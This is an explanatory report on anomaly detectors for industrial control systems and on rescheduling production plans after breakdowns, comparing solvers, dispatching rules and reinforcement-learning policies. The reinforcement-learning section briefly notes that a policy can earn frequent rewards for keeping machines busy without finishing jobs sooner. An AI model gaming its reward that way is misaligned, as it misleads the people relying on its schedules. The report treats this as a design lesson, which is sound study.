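Blakely added the same types of artificial disturbance to sensor and control signals recorded during normal operation, scaling each disturbance to the signal's usual range. The detectors had a false-alarm limit of 0.1%. With one reading every 30 seconds, a detector makes 2,880 decisions a day, so this limit allows about three false alarms a day. A limit of 1% would allow about 29.

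The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged at the second of four severity levels. The classical detectors include the T² statistic and principal component analysis. The neural detectors are an autoencoder and a network that forecasts the next readings.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real facility | Neural, simulator | Neural, real facility |
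|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Small changes to control settings | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Related measurements shifted together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Loss of sensor precision | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Old readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

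The neural networks detected most disturbances far less reliably on the real data than in the simulator. The best classical detectors still worked on five of the seven disturbances, but almost entirely missed the oscillating flow, which they had detected in the simulator. The comparison in the table favors the classical group, because it uses the best of four classical detectors for each disturbance and only the best of two neural ones. A plant that ran all four classical detectors to get these results could have up to 12 false alarms a day instead of three.

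Detectors that did well in the simulator tended to do well at the real facility, but about 22% of pairs ranked in the opposite order there, and in some analyses the correlation was not statistically significant. A simulator may help a plant shortlist detectors, but the plant has to measure detection rates on its own data.

The comparison covers only two processes, so differences between a chemical plant and a sodium loop could explain part of the drop. The sodium facility ran almost entirely at steady state, and Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often change over or restart. Blakely also set the thresholds using the same data that trained the detectors, so the false-alarm rate in live use could be above 0.1%.

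*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop using real faults in a pilot distillation plant, some of which the operators caused on purpose. The study tested 30 detectors and measured F1, which combines precision with the share of faults caught and has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.86 on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and 0.53 on the pilot plant. The paper attributes the drop to faults that develop gradually, controllers that compensate for them, and sensor noise 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulator. Even these scores are probably higher than they would be in a normal factory, because 25% to 41% of the test data were anomalous and precision falls when faults are rarer.

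The two studies differ on which detectors are better. In the pilot plant, the best neural networks beat the best classical methods, with an average F1 of 0.62 against 0.56. The studies tested different faults, and Hartung and colleagues tuned each detector to each dataset, whereas Blakely used one configuration throughout and a strict limit on false alarms. The evidence does not show that either type is better in general, but both studies show that simulator scores poorly predict performance on real equipment. More tests on production data are now possible because *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) provides labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

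### Manipulated sensor data

Blakely (2026) designed the disturbances in *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* to represent cyberattacks. An attacker who can alter sensor data may be able to hide a fault from the detector. Blakely notes that each altered reading can look acceptable while the changes add up to something serious.

The detectors in the comparison failed most clearly on replayed readings. These had been recorded during normal operation, so their values looked normal, and even the best detectors flagged almost none of them. Fixed limit alarms raised no false alarms, but they caught almost nothing until the disturbances became severe.

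Detectors that measure different things can catch some of the faults that the others miss. One detector in the comparison measured only how readings changed, and it rated a sensor stuck at a wrong value as more normal than a healthy one. Detectors that checked the values themselves caught the stuck sensor easily. Using both kinds also helps when a sensor is stuck because of an ordinary fault rather than an attack.

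None of the simulated attackers adapted to the detector. An attacker who could study its responses would be harder to catch, so Blakely's detection rates do not show how well the detector would protect a plant against a skilled attacker.

Manipulated data can also trigger an alarm for a fault that does not exist. In closed-loop operation, anyone who can trigger a false alarm can change the production plan. Before a costly action, staff or software can check the alarm against a measurement that does not pass through the same network, such as a reading from a handheld thermometer.

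### Weighing false alarms against missed faults

Experts disagree about whether missed defects or false alarms are worse. Baitieva and colleagues say that passing a defective part costs significantly more than flagging a good one. Maghsoodloo, in course notes on quality control, calls false alarms very expensive and disruptive to manufacturing. Both can be right, because Baitieva and colleagues sort parts for human inspection, while an alarm on Maghsoodloo's control charts can interrupt the whole process.

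Stopping a line when an alarm sounds is worthwhile if the alarm's precision multiplied by the time saved when it is true exceeds the length of the stop. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and catching a real fault early avoids an 81-minute stoppage, the average recovery time that Siemens reports. At 9% precision, each alarm saves an average of 7 minutes but stops the line for 10, so automatic stopping loses production. At 49%, it saves an average of 40 minutes for the same 10-minute stop. The break-even precision is 10/81, or about 12%. It would be lower if the fault could also damage the machine. A risk of injury calls for a separate safety function rather than a calculation of lost minutes.

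False alarms do more harm when flagged parts are scrapped, because scrapping can't be undone. In the plant with 10,000 parts a day, scrapping every flagged part would destroy about 100 good ones. If each part costs $20 to make, the plant would lose $2,000 a day in good parts to remove 9.5 defective ones, or about $210 per defective part. That cost may be reasonable for a brake component but not for a toy with a paint bubble.

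Suppose flagged parts get a second inspection that costs $1 a part, catches 95% of the defects among them and wrongly rejects 5% of the good parts. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, precision rises from 9% to 64% and the cost falls to about $23 for each defect removed. The two stages together catch 90% of defects instead of 95%. Wheat and colleagues suggest prioritizing fewer false alarms when false alarms cause direct waste and a later inspection can catch missed defects. Missed defects matter more when products leave the plant straight after the check.

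How much a new schedule delays production depends on which machine raised the alarm. In the two-machine plant, a half-hour check on M1 delays the whole plan, but a check on M2 causes no delay if it fits into that machine's spare hour. An alarm with 9% precision could therefore justify checking M2 automatically but not M1. Moving jobs to other machines disrupts work that people have already prepared, so it requires stronger evidence than a check does.

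A plant can account for these differences by giving one detector several thresholds. The detector could request an inspection at a moderately high score, propose a new schedule at a higher one, and stop the line only at the highest. The strictest threshold needs the most data. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes data from 2,995 normal parts, and the plant has to collect a new set when the process changes.

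## How a production plan is recomputed after a disruption

Suppose the alarm on M1 is correct. The bearing fails at hour 2, just as job B leaves the machine, and the repair will take until hour 5. Jobs A and C still need M1, so the plant can't follow the plan that would have finished at hour 10. A planner or a program has to work out a new one.

### The job-shop problem

Researchers call this kind of task the job-shop problem. Each job j is a fixed sequence of operations, and its operation k occupies one particular machine for a processing time p(j, k). A schedule gives every operation a start time S(j, k). The aim is to make the makespan, Cmax, as short as possible. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, state three constraints:

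S(j, k+1) ≥ S(j, k) + p(j, k)

S(j, k) ≥ S(i, l) + p(i, l) or S(i, l) ≥ S(j, k) + p(j, k), if both operations need the same machine

Cmax ≥ S(j, k) + p(j, k)

The first constraint keeps the operations of a job in order, the second prevents a machine from performing two operations at once, and the third defines the makespan. For A and B on M1, the second constraint means that either A starts at least two hours after B starts, or B starts at least three hours after A starts.

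The problem is hard because the solver must choose the order of jobs on each machine. A machine can process n jobs in n! orders, so a shop with m machines has up to (n!)ᵐ combinations. The two-machine plant, with three jobs, has 36. Ten jobs on ten machines have about 4 × 10⁶⁵. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these without examining them one by one, but the problem is NP-hard, and the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the shop.

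*SLAB* (Zhang, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) tested scheduling methods on orders of different sizes in a simulated factory that builds room-sized modules for tower blocks. Each module goes through about 22 operations on 25 stations. With orders of ten modules, Google's constraint solver CP-SAT proved 83 of 100 schedules optimal within five minutes. With orders of 80 modules, the solver did much worse than "shortest operation first", a dispatching rule that a foreman could apply by hand. Given ten minutes and no starting plan, the solver produced schedules that averaged 724.5 hours, compared with 620.3 hours for the rule.

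Two additions let the scheduling problem represent a breakdown. In a flexible job shop, an operation can run on any of several machines, perhaps at different speeds, so the scheduler has to choose the machine as well as the order. Lassoued and colleagues also forbid operations from starting on a machine while it is down. They assume that an interrupted operation resumes where it stopped, so a plant that has to scrap a half-finished part needs a different constraint.

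### Waiting for M1 or using a spare machine

The simplest response is to keep the plan and start everything later. The alternative here is to use a spare machine, M3, which can do the same work as M1 but takes twice as long. The table compares the two responses, assuming that M3 is idle and needs no preparation.

| Job | Delay everything: first machine | Delay everything: M2 | Move A: first machine | Move A: M2 |
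|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | M1, hour 0 to 2 | hour 2 to 6 | M1, hour 0 to 2 | hour 2 to 6 |
| A | M1, hour 5 to 8 | hour 8 to 10 | M3, hour 2 to 8 | hour 8 to 10 |
| C | M1, hour 8 to 12 | hour 12 to 13 | M1, hour 5 to 9 | hour 10 to 11 |

Delaying everything gives a makespan of 13 hours, and moving A to M3 gives 11.

No plan can finish before hour 11. If A and C both stay on M1, they occupy it until hour 12, and the last one still needs at least an hour on M2. If both go to M3, they occupy it until hour 16. So M1 and M3 must each take one job. If A goes to M3, M2 cannot start A before hour 8 or C before hour 9, and the two jobs together need three hours there, so they cannot finish before hour 11. If C goes to M3, it reaches M2 at hour 10 and needs one more hour, which also takes the plan to at least hour 11.

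Moving C therefore also takes 11 hours, but if the repair overruns by an hour, the plan with C on M3 finishes at hour 12, while the plan with A on M3 still finishes at hour 11. Software that minimises only the predicted makespan rates the two plans equally, even though moving A is safer.

The right choice also depends on how long the repair takes. The next table covers two repairs, greasing the bearing (half an hour) and replacing it (six hours), and adds a case in which M3 needs an hour of setup before it can start on A.

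| M1 is out of action for | Delay everything | Move A to M3 | Move A to M3 after an hour of setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 10.5 hours | 10 hours | 11 hours |
| 3 hours | 13 hours | 11 hours | 12 hours |
| 6 hours | 16 hours | 13 hours | 13 hours |

With setup, moving A costs half an hour if the bearing only needs grease and saves three hours if it needs replacing.

### When to replan and how much to change

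A rescheduling policy specifies when to make a new plan and how to make it (*Bayesian dynamic scheduling of multipurpose batch processes under incomplete look-ahead information*, 2025).

A plant can replan at fixed intervals, after certain events, or both. If the two-machine plant replans every four hours, it doesn't respond to the breakdown until hour 4. A then occupies M3 from hour 4 to hour 10, and the best possible makespan is 12 hours instead of 11. Replanning on events avoids this delay, and Lassoued and colleagues cite a study in which it also greatly reduced computation without making the schedules worse. But no single event triggers a new plan when a problem builds gradually, such as M1 losing two minutes on every job, so Lassoued and colleagues favour combining event triggers with periodic checks.

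Rescheduling can also start at a threshold. The Bayesian scheduler estimates how many operations can no longer run as planned and makes a new schedule when they exceed a set percentage of the original plan, so minor delays don't change the plan.

For the second part, most researchers use a 2003 classification by Vieira and colleagues, which *EasySched* (2019) summarises. Right-shift rescheduling delays start times but keeps every job on its machine and in its place in the queue. Partial rescheduling changes only the affected operations, such as A in the example. Total rescheduling replans everything that has not started. Right-shifting takes almost no computing time. Total rescheduling takes the most and can cause schedule instability, because it may change work that people have already prepared.

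A plant can also prepare for disruptions by leaving slack time between operations, or it can work without a plan and choose the next job each time a machine becomes free.

In the SLAB study, the best response depended on the disruption. Zhang and colleagues interrupted 20 simulated orders of 50 modules after 40% of the operations were fixed, and compared several ways of replanning the rest. The table gives the average makespan in hours. The dispatching rule gives priority to the module that faces the longest wait, for example while concrete cures. The learned policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

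| Disruption | Delay everything | Dispatching rule | CP-SAT, 30 seconds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short breakdown of the busiest station | 412.0 | 423.1 | 410.8 | 412.3 |
| An operation takes longer than planned | 415.9 | 425.4 | 413.4 | 412.1 |
| Material arrives late for one module | 442.3 | 424.5 | 422.6 | 409.7 |
| An urgent module arrives | 544.3 | 428.1 | 420.3 | 415.9 |
| Average computing time | under 0.01 s | 0.8 s | 30 s | 4.1 s |

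After a short breakdown, delaying all the remaining work (a right-shift) was as good as replanning with the learned policy and only about an hour worse than replanning with the solver. Replanning with the rule was 11 hours worse than a right-shift, because it replaced the rest of the learned policy's original plan with a poorer one. A right-shift is less suitable for an urgent module, because it puts the module behind work that could have waited.

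The learned policy beat the solver on longer breakdowns, by 2.2 hours when the station was out for 8 hours and by 8.4 hours when it was out for 24. Across all types of disruption, the policy made about 563 changes to the plan on average when replanning, compared with 254 for the solver.

Small variations in timing may not justify a new plan. *BOLT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar simulated factory where a few heavy vehicles carry the modules between stations. When durations varied by up to 30%, keeping the original schedule was at most 0.7% worse than replanning. In the SLAB study, however, when the waits for curing and drying varied widely, keeping the plan and shifting it in time made the makespan 14% longer than replanning did. These waits last up to two days, so a large error in one probably disturbs the plan more than a large error in an operation lasting a few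 hours.

### Dispatching rules, solvers and search

A dispatching rule is based only on the jobs and machines available now. In a flexible shop, one part of the rule chooses the job and another chooses the machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* (Tang, Zakwan and colleagues, 2026) combines five job rules with two machine rules.

In the two-machine plant, the makespan depends on the machine rule. With "shortest first" as the job rule, A goes before C. If the machine rule is "shortest processing time", both jobs wait for M1, because it is twice as fast as M3, and the makespan is 13 hours. If the machine rule is "earliest completion", A can take either machine, since it would finish at hour 8 on both. C then finishes sooner on the other machine, and the makespan is 11 hours. Applying "earliest completion" requires knowing when M1 will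 be back, whereas "shortest processing time" does not account for the breakdown.

Constraint programming searches the whole remaining plan. The user gives the solver the constraints above, with the start times as variables. The solver tries a decision, works out what follows from it, and undoes it if the result cannot beat the best plan found so far. The argument that no plan for the broken-down plant finishes before hour 11 is a small example of this reasoning. Once the solver has an 11-hour plan, it can discard every plan that leaves both jobs on M1 without checking which goes first. If the solver finishes the search, it has proved that its plan is optimal; otherwise, it runs out of time and returns the best plan found and a lower bound on the makespan.

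Integer programming turns each "or" into a yes-or-no variable. For A and B on M1, let y be 0 if B goes first and 1 if A does:

S(A) ≥ S(B) + 2 − 100y

S(B) ≥ S(A) + 3 − 100(1 − y)

With y = 0, the first line makes A wait for B and the second has no effect. The solver starts from an easier version in which y can be a fraction. At y = ½, both lines are so loose that A and B can run on M1 at the same time, so the easier version gives a poor estimate of the true makespan and the solver has to test many combinations. This is one reason integer programming is competitive only on small job shops, according to a comparison that *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) cites. The same paper reports a benchmark of four constraint solvers on 332 job shops with up to 1,000 jobs and 1,000 machines. OptalCP and CP Optimizer proved the most schedules optimal, but Hexaly found the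 best schedules for shops with tens of thousands of operations.

Metaheuristics search for a good plan without proving that it is the best one. A genetic algorithm keeps a collection of complete schedules, combines and alters them at random, and retains the better ones. A memetic algorithm also improves each new schedule by small local changes, such as swapping two neighbouring jobs. Both can start from the old plan and stop at any time. Their settings need a lot of tuning, and they usually have to search again when the problem changes.

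### Reinforcement learning

A learned policy does most of its computing during training, before the disruption. In the SLAB study, training took 2.8 hours on a graphics processor, and the trained policy could then schedule 80 modules in 13 seconds on one ordinary processor core. Tang and colleagues describe a simple version, and the two-machine plant at hour 2 illustrates how its parts work together.

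The state lists each job's next operation, when each job is available, and when each machine is free. At hour 2, jobs A and C are waiting for their first operations. M1 is free from hour 5, M2 from hour 6, and M3 immediately.

The policy's action can be to assign a job to a machine, such as "A on M3", or to apply one of a set of dispatching rules. Tang and colleagues let the policy choose among their ten rule pairs at each event. This makes training easier and the decisions simpler to interpret, but the policy can't make an assignment that none of the rules would make. *DSevolve* (2026) uses a similar design with rules written by a language model.

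The reward for each action is the makespan of the partial schedule before the action minus the makespan after it. B finishes at hour 6, so the partial makespan starts at 6. If A goes to M3 and C to M1, the partial makespan rises to 8, 9, 10 and 11 as the four remaining operations enter the schedule. The rewards are −2, −1, −1 and −1, which total −5. If both jobs wait for M1, the rewards are −2, −4, 0 and −1, which total −7. The total is always 6 minus the final makespan, so a higher total means a shorter schedule.

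The first reward is −2 in both cases, because A finishes at hour 8 on either machine. The benefit of using M3 appears only when C needs a machine, so training has to link that later reward to the earlier choice.

Other designs are meant to give earlier or more reliable feedback. SLAB and BOLT base the policy's reward on a lower bound on the final makespan, which also counts work not yet scheduled. Lassoued and colleagues give a single reward at the end, equal to minus the makespan. In their experiments, this worked better than frequent rewards for keeping machines busy. A policy can earn those frequent rewards without finishing the jobs any sooner, for example by occupying a machine with work that nobody needs yet.

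Some actions are impossible, such as starting a job on a broken machine. Masking removes them before the policy chooses. The neural network gives each action i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores to probabilities:

probability of action i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose the scores are 2 for "A on M1", 1 for "A on M3" and 0 for "leave A waiting". These scores give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. When M1 breaks down, the software masks "A on M1" by replacing its score with a very large negative number. The probability of that action falls to zero, and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. Lassoued and colleagues trained one policy with masking and another without it on a shop with 15 jobs and 15 machines. The policy without masking trained less steadily and ended with a lower reward. A mask blocks only the actions that are impossible according to the software's data,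 so it depends on an accurate record of which machines are working.

The training orders matter as much as the method. Zhang and colleagues trained the SLAB policy on orders of ten modules, where modules spend most of their idle time curing or drying and seldom queue for a station. The factory would use the policy for orders of 50 and 80 modules, where queues cause most of the idle time. A policy trained with realistic waits encountered too few queues, and its schedules for the larger orders were 3% to 4% longer than those of a policy trained with all waits cut in half.

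### How learned policies compare with rules

Four simulation studies from 2026 give a mixed picture of how much reinforcement learning adds.

Lassoued and colleagues tested their policies against 12 dispatching rules, with every method facing the same random breakdowns. On 20 small shops, with up to 10 jobs and 5 machines, the policies' makespan (the time taken to finish all jobs) was 3% shorter than the rules' average. On larger shops, from 15 jobs on 15 machines to 100 jobs on 20, it was about 1% shorter. They conclude that their method consistently outperformed traditional rules.

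That conclusion depends on comparing the policies with the average rule, but a plant would choose a good one. Against the best rule for each small shop, the margin shrinks to about 0.8%. On the larger shops, the best rule beat the policy by 1.4% with 50 jobs on 15 machines and by 0.5% with 100 jobs on 20. The policy won at the other six sizes, by no more than 1.1%. Choosing the best rule after seeing the results favors the rules, but a plant could come close to that choice by simulating all 12 overnight. When new jobs also arrived at random, in shops with 6 to 9 jobs and 4 machines, the policies were about 2% better than the rules on average.

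In a harder test, Tang and colleagues compared their policy with the best of the ten rule pairs for each run and with Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver, which replanned whenever a job arrived. The shops had six machines. The table gives the average makespan when jobs arrived quickly.

| Type of shop | Gurobi, up to 60 seconds per arrival | Learned policy | Best rule pair |
|---|---|---|---|
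| Similar jobs and machines, 20 jobs | 307 | 338 | 378 |
| Similar jobs and machines, 40 jobs | 560 | 595 | 619 |
| Long and short jobs, one fast machine, 20 jobs | 1,642 | 1,478 | 1,499 |

In the shops with similar jobs, the solver was best and the policy clearly beat the rules. In the mixed shop, the solver came last because it planned only for the jobs already present and filled the fast machine with short jobs just before long ones arrived. The policy had trained on similar simulated arrivals and could learn to leave room for them. Its advantage over the solver therefore probably came more from this training than from speed, and a solver given a forecast might recover some of the loss. The policy's lead over the best rule pair was only 1.4%, less than the variation across the 15 runs.

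In the shops with similar jobs, all three methods performed within 1% of each other when jobs arrived slowly. Each job was nearly finished before the next one came, so there was little to schedule.

In the SLAB study, without disruptions, the learned policy beat the shortest-operation rule by 2.2% with 10 modules and by 8.1% with 80. It won on all 100 orders with 50 or 80 modules. BOLT has the widest margin. With 80 modules and three vehicles, its makespan was 13% shorter than that of the best pair of rules, but with one vehicle it lost to the best pair by 1.5%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to help most in large shops where several scarce resources interact, and to add little where one bottleneck or a slow flow of orders leaves little to decide.

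### Whether solvers had the same time

A learned policy looks better when its competitors have too little time or are missing from the test. Lassoued and colleagues left out exact solvers and metaheuristics because they considered them impractical when conditions keep changing. That reason is doubtful for small shops. In the SLAB study, the exact solver CP-SAT replanned orders of 10 modules in 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 0.47 seconds for the learned policy. The solver's plans were also 0.6 to 3.4 hours shorter, and it proved at least 97 of 100 plans optimal for every type of disruption.

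In larger shops, the policy often produced shorter schedules than the solver, even when the solver had more time. Zhang and colleagues gave CP-SAT ten minutes for orders of 50 and 80 modules and let it start from the schedule produced by the shortest-operation rule. The policy took 6 and 13 seconds, respectively, and its schedules were 6.6% and 7.6% shorter. Neither running the solver for half an hour on 20 orders of each size nor using 16 parallel search processes instead of 4 on the 80-module orders closed the gap.

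In *BOLT*'s breakdown tests, the learned policy replanned in 7 to 14 seconds. The CP-SAT solver, given 1 or 10 seconds, returned the delayed plan unchanged. A genetic algorithm found shorter schedules than the policy but needed 33 to 120 seconds. *BOLT* also compared the policy with CP-SAT on planning before any disruption, using its largest batch with three vehicles and giving CP-SAT an hour. The policy's makespan was 4.2% shorter. The solver's lower bound was still 34% away from its own best plan on average, so the comparison does not establish how close either schedule was to optimal.

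Some researchers compare schedules with the one CP-SAT finds in an hour, which they treat as nearly optimal. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) does this on standard test problems. This is a reasonable way to measure quality, but it does not show what a solver can do while a machine is down. The SLAB and BOLT comparisons also used only one exact solver. Other solvers did better on some problem sizes in the benchmark of 332 job shops, so a different one might have narrowed the gap.

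The value of a faster replan depends on what has to wait for it. After the short breakdown in the SLAB study, the solver took about 26 seconds longer than the policy and returned a plan that was 1.5 hours shorter. If the repair takes hours, there is time to wait for the solver. The delay matters more if the whole line stands still until the new plan arrives. Siemens estimates that downtime costs a large car plant $2.3 million an hour, so 30 seconds would cost about $19,000.

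A plant can combine methods. When CP-SAT started from the SLAB policy's schedules for 50 and 80 modules, it shortened them by another 0.7% and 0.5% in ten minutes and produced the best plans in the study. After a breakdown, the policy could supply a first plan within seconds, and a solver could improve the later part while the first jobs run.

### From simulation to working plants

The margins in all four studies come from simulations, not from a running factory. *BOLT* contains no production records from a plant. In *SLAB*, the order of operations comes from a Singapore government guidebook, but the researchers estimated the durations and chose the number of stations. The breakdowns and arrivals in the other two studies come from probability distributions.

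Most evidence from working plants concerns conventional planning software, and the main difficulties were with data and people. Grumbach and Görlitz (2026), in *APEX*, review several cases for Qunevo, a German company that develops scheduling software. In a manufacturing case reported by Eriksson and colleagues in 2022, the software updated its plan once a day, but the shop floor changed faster, and employees repeatedly overrode the plan. Distrust of the system and organisational problems also limited its use. Kjellsdotter Ivert and Jonsson studied three manufacturers in 2011 and found faulty data, poorly designed models and dependence on consultants. Their cases involved planning over longer periods, so they are weaker evidence about decisions made within minutes. *A framework for production rescheduling in sociotechnical manufacturing environments* (2016), which draws on long observation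 of two industrial sites, also describes a gap between theory and practice in handling machine stoppages and changes in demand.

A daily update would be useless for the breakdown of M1. The plant would finish all three jobs by hour 13 even if it only waited for the repair, and the software might not register the fault until after that.

Plans also fail when the model leaves out something the plant needs. As Grumbach and Görlitz point out, a machine may be free when the technician who sets it up is busy. If the only person who can set up M3 is busy until hour 5, A leaves M3 at hour 11 and M2 at hour 13, so the makespan is 13 hours, the same as waiting for M1. A scheduler without the technician's hours would still predict a makespan of 11 hours.

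The SLAB study measured a much larger error of this kind. Zhang and colleagues had three neural networks plan as if a module could move on as soon as an operation ended, then shifted the plans to allow for curing and drying. The resulting schedules were 42% to 133% longer than those the same networks produced when the software enforced these waits during planning. Good scheduling methods differ from each other by only a few percent.

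The policy's advantage can also disappear when the plant has a limit that wasn't in the training. With unlimited space for waiting modules, the SLAB policy beat the shortest-operation rule by about 8% on orders of 50. With space for only 12, the two were equal, and CP-SAT was 3% better than both after two minutes. A mask kept the policy within the new limit by removing any action that would exceed it, but the policy had never learned to plan around that limit.

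## When rescheduling makes production worse

A new plan creates work that the makespan doesn't measure. When M1 broke down at hour 2, moving job A to M3 saved two hours, but somebody had to carry A's material to another machine, load another program and warn the person running M2 that A would arrive two hours late. One such change takes little work, but software that changes the plan after every alarm causes schedule instability, which means frequent changes that disturb work already prepared. Scheduling researchers also call this nervousness.

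### Measuring a change of plan

Most measures compare the start time s of each operation in the old plan with its start time s′ in the new one. Geiger (2010), in *On the comparison of plans*, traces most of them to a 1993 proposal by Wu and colleagues, which adds up the shifts in both directions:

total shift = Σ |s′ − s|

A 1994 variant counts only operations that start earlier than planned. A delay already shows up in the makespan, whereas an early start means that material, tools and machine programs have to be ready sooner. Other measures count operations that swap places, which matters when jobs travel on a belt and can't overtake each other. Geiger's own measure gives more weight to changes in the near future, because people and suppliers have less time to adjust to them:

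instability = Σ I^(min(s, s′) − t₀) × |s′ − s|

Here t₀ is the time of the change and I is a number below 1. With I = 0.9 per hour, shifting an operation due in seven hours counts about half as much as an equal shift to one due immediately.

The table applies these measures to the two responses to the three-hour breakdown of M1, each compared with the original plan.

| Measure | Delay everything | Move A to M3 |
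|---|---|---|
| Operations that start at a different time | 4 | 2 |
| Operations that change machine | 0 | 1 |
| Total shift in start times | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| Shift towards earlier starts | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| Geiger's measure, I = 0.9 | 7.9 | 1.8 |

By most of these measures, moving A disturbs the plan less than delaying everything, although delay sounds more cautious. The ranking reverses in a plant where changing machines costs more than waiting, for example because moving A requires a crane.

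### What the changes cost

Rescheduling most directly wastes set-up work. If a crew has fitted A's tools to M1 and the new plan moves A, they have to remove those tools and fit them again elsewhere. Material waiting beside M1 is now in the wrong place, and the technician who can set up M3 may be on another shift. A cancelled batch can also leave a supplier with stock that nobody wants, as *Bayesian dynamic scheduling of multipurpose batch processes under incomplete look-ahead information* points out.

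Moving one task in a tightly packed schedule can also set off a cascade of further moves, as *Reallocation Problems in Scheduling* (2013) describes. The paper proves that slack limits the cascade. With enough slack and jobs of equal length, the number of jobs that have to move grows only as fast as log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. For a million jobs, log* n is 5. But slack means leaving capacity idle when nothing goes wrong.

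There is little evidence from working plants about these problems. *Schedule nervousness in a manufacturing system* (2004), a case study of a shoe manufacturer, remarked that researchers had studied the subject for almost three decades with very little evidence from the field. Simulations often leave these problems out. The Bayesian scheduling study counts changes to the plan but assumes that switching a machine between types of task takes no time, which removes one of the main reasons to avoid changes.

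### Remedies and what they give up

A frozen period is a stretch of the schedule, starting now, that the software may not change. *A framework for dynamic rescheduling problems* (Larsen and Pranzo, 2019) applies it to operations that are already running or about to start. The freeze protects work people have prepared, but the plant loses any improvement that needs a quick change. A breakdown has to override the freeze, because jobs can't start on a broken machine. If the software treats every alarm as a breakdown, false alarms override the freeze too.

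A penalty for change makes the solver weigh each moved operation against the time it saves. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the SLAB study's simulated module factory. They counted one change for each operation that switched stations and one for each start time that moved by more than an hour. The table shows the average number of changes after a disruption and the new makespan relative to that of the previous plan.

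| Disruption | Solver, no penalty | Solver, penalty of half an hour per change | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short breakdown, 10 modules | 163 changes, 1.6% shorter | 0.2 changes, 0.1% shorter | 12 changes, no difference |
| Short breakdown, 50 modules | 61 changes, 0.2% shorter | 7 changes, 0.1% longer | 402 changes, 0.2% longer |
| One drying or curing time doubles, 50 modules | 247 changes, 0.5% longer | 30 changes, 1.1% longer | 274 changes, no difference |

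After the short breakdown with 50 modules, the learned policy made about 400 changes and ended with a slightly longer plan. Its reward contains no term for stability, so it wasn't trained to preserve the old plan. With 10 modules, the penalty for changes prevented a gain of about 1.5%, but that gain probably had little to do with the breakdown, because the old plan came from the learned policy and the solver usually finds shorter schedules for small orders anyway. After the waiting time doubled, making fewer changes did increase production time. A larger penalty isn't necessarily better. After the breakdown with 50 modules, raising it from half an hour to two hours left the number of changes at about seven and made the plan 1.0% longer.

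Some changes bring no benefit, and a solver can avoid these without a penalty. The Bayesian scheduler first minimises cost, then picks the lowest-cost plan that changes the old plan least. In the two-machine plant, moving either A or C to M3 gave a makespan of 11 hours. Moving A shifts start times by 3 hours in total and moving C by 9, so this rule would move A.

Software can also reject a plan that changes too much. *CASCADE* (Bi, 2026) describes a system in which the machines' software agents negotiate a repair to the schedule. If the repaired schedule differs too much from the old one, the system discards it and requests offers from more machines. If the limit is strict, the time available for replanning can run out before any plan passes.

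The last remedy is to keep the old plan unless the predicted gain from changing it reaches a set minimum. Suppose M3 needs an hour of set-up and the plant requires a gain of at least two hours. The plant would move A if the repair was expected to take six hours, but not if it was expected to take three, even though moving A would then save an hour. Because the test uses the predicted gain, a wrong repair estimate can still let a bad change through.

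Requiring a minimum gain before rescheduling should not make waiting the default. In the *BOLT* simulations, Zhang and colleagues stopped the machine with the most remaining work for a fifth of the planned makespan. Replanning with the learned policy produced schedules 12% to 19% shorter than those produced by delaying everything.

### How often to replan

Researchers disagree about how often to replan. In *Evaluating periodic rescheduling policies using a rolling horizon framework*, Stevenson, Fukasawa and Ricardez-Sandoval cite studies that recommend replanning as often as possible and others in which replanning too often hurts performance. Their own simulation used job data from a real testing facility with nearly 200 processes, and new jobs were the only disturbance. Replanning four times a day worked best at normal load. When the facility replanned only every five days, jobs took about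 twice as long from arrival to completion, although it finished only about 5% fewer of them.

When Stevenson and colleagues cut the capacity of every process to one eighth, the ranking of replanning frequencies by completed jobs nearly reversed. Plans made less often also looked further ahead, which helped when jobs competed for scarce machines, so the reversal does not show that replanning less often is better in itself. The study assumed no penalty for changing the plan, which favours frequent replanning.

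Larsen and Pranzo compared rules for triggering a new plan when operations take longer than expected. They tested the rules on a job shop with ten jobs and ten machines, and on a single machine where the aim was to finish important jobs early. The loss in the table is the gap between the result and the best possible plan if every duration had been known in advance.

| The software replans when | Job shop: replans | Job shop: loss | Single machine: replans | Single machine: loss |
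|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any duration has changed | 73 | 3.75% | not tested | not tested |
| Durations have changed by 10 time units in total | 50 | 3.75% | 20 | 2.3% |
| The predicted result has changed | 26 | 3.78% | 31 | 0.4% |
| Durations have changed by 100 time units in total | 15 | 3.95% | 5 | 39% |

In the job shop, replanning five times as often reduced the loss by only 0.2 percentage points. On the single machine, infrequent replanning led to much worse results. A plant therefore can't copy its replanning rule from another plant, but it can test several rules on its own records. Replanning when the predicted result changes worked well in both problems.

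Getting information earlier helped more than replanning more often. In the job shop, learning an operation's duration 200 time units before it started, instead of 100, helped more than allowing a new plan every time unit instead of every ten. A detector that warns early could therefore help more than a faster scheduler. However, the early information in these simulations was always correct, while a detector's warnings are sometimes wrong.

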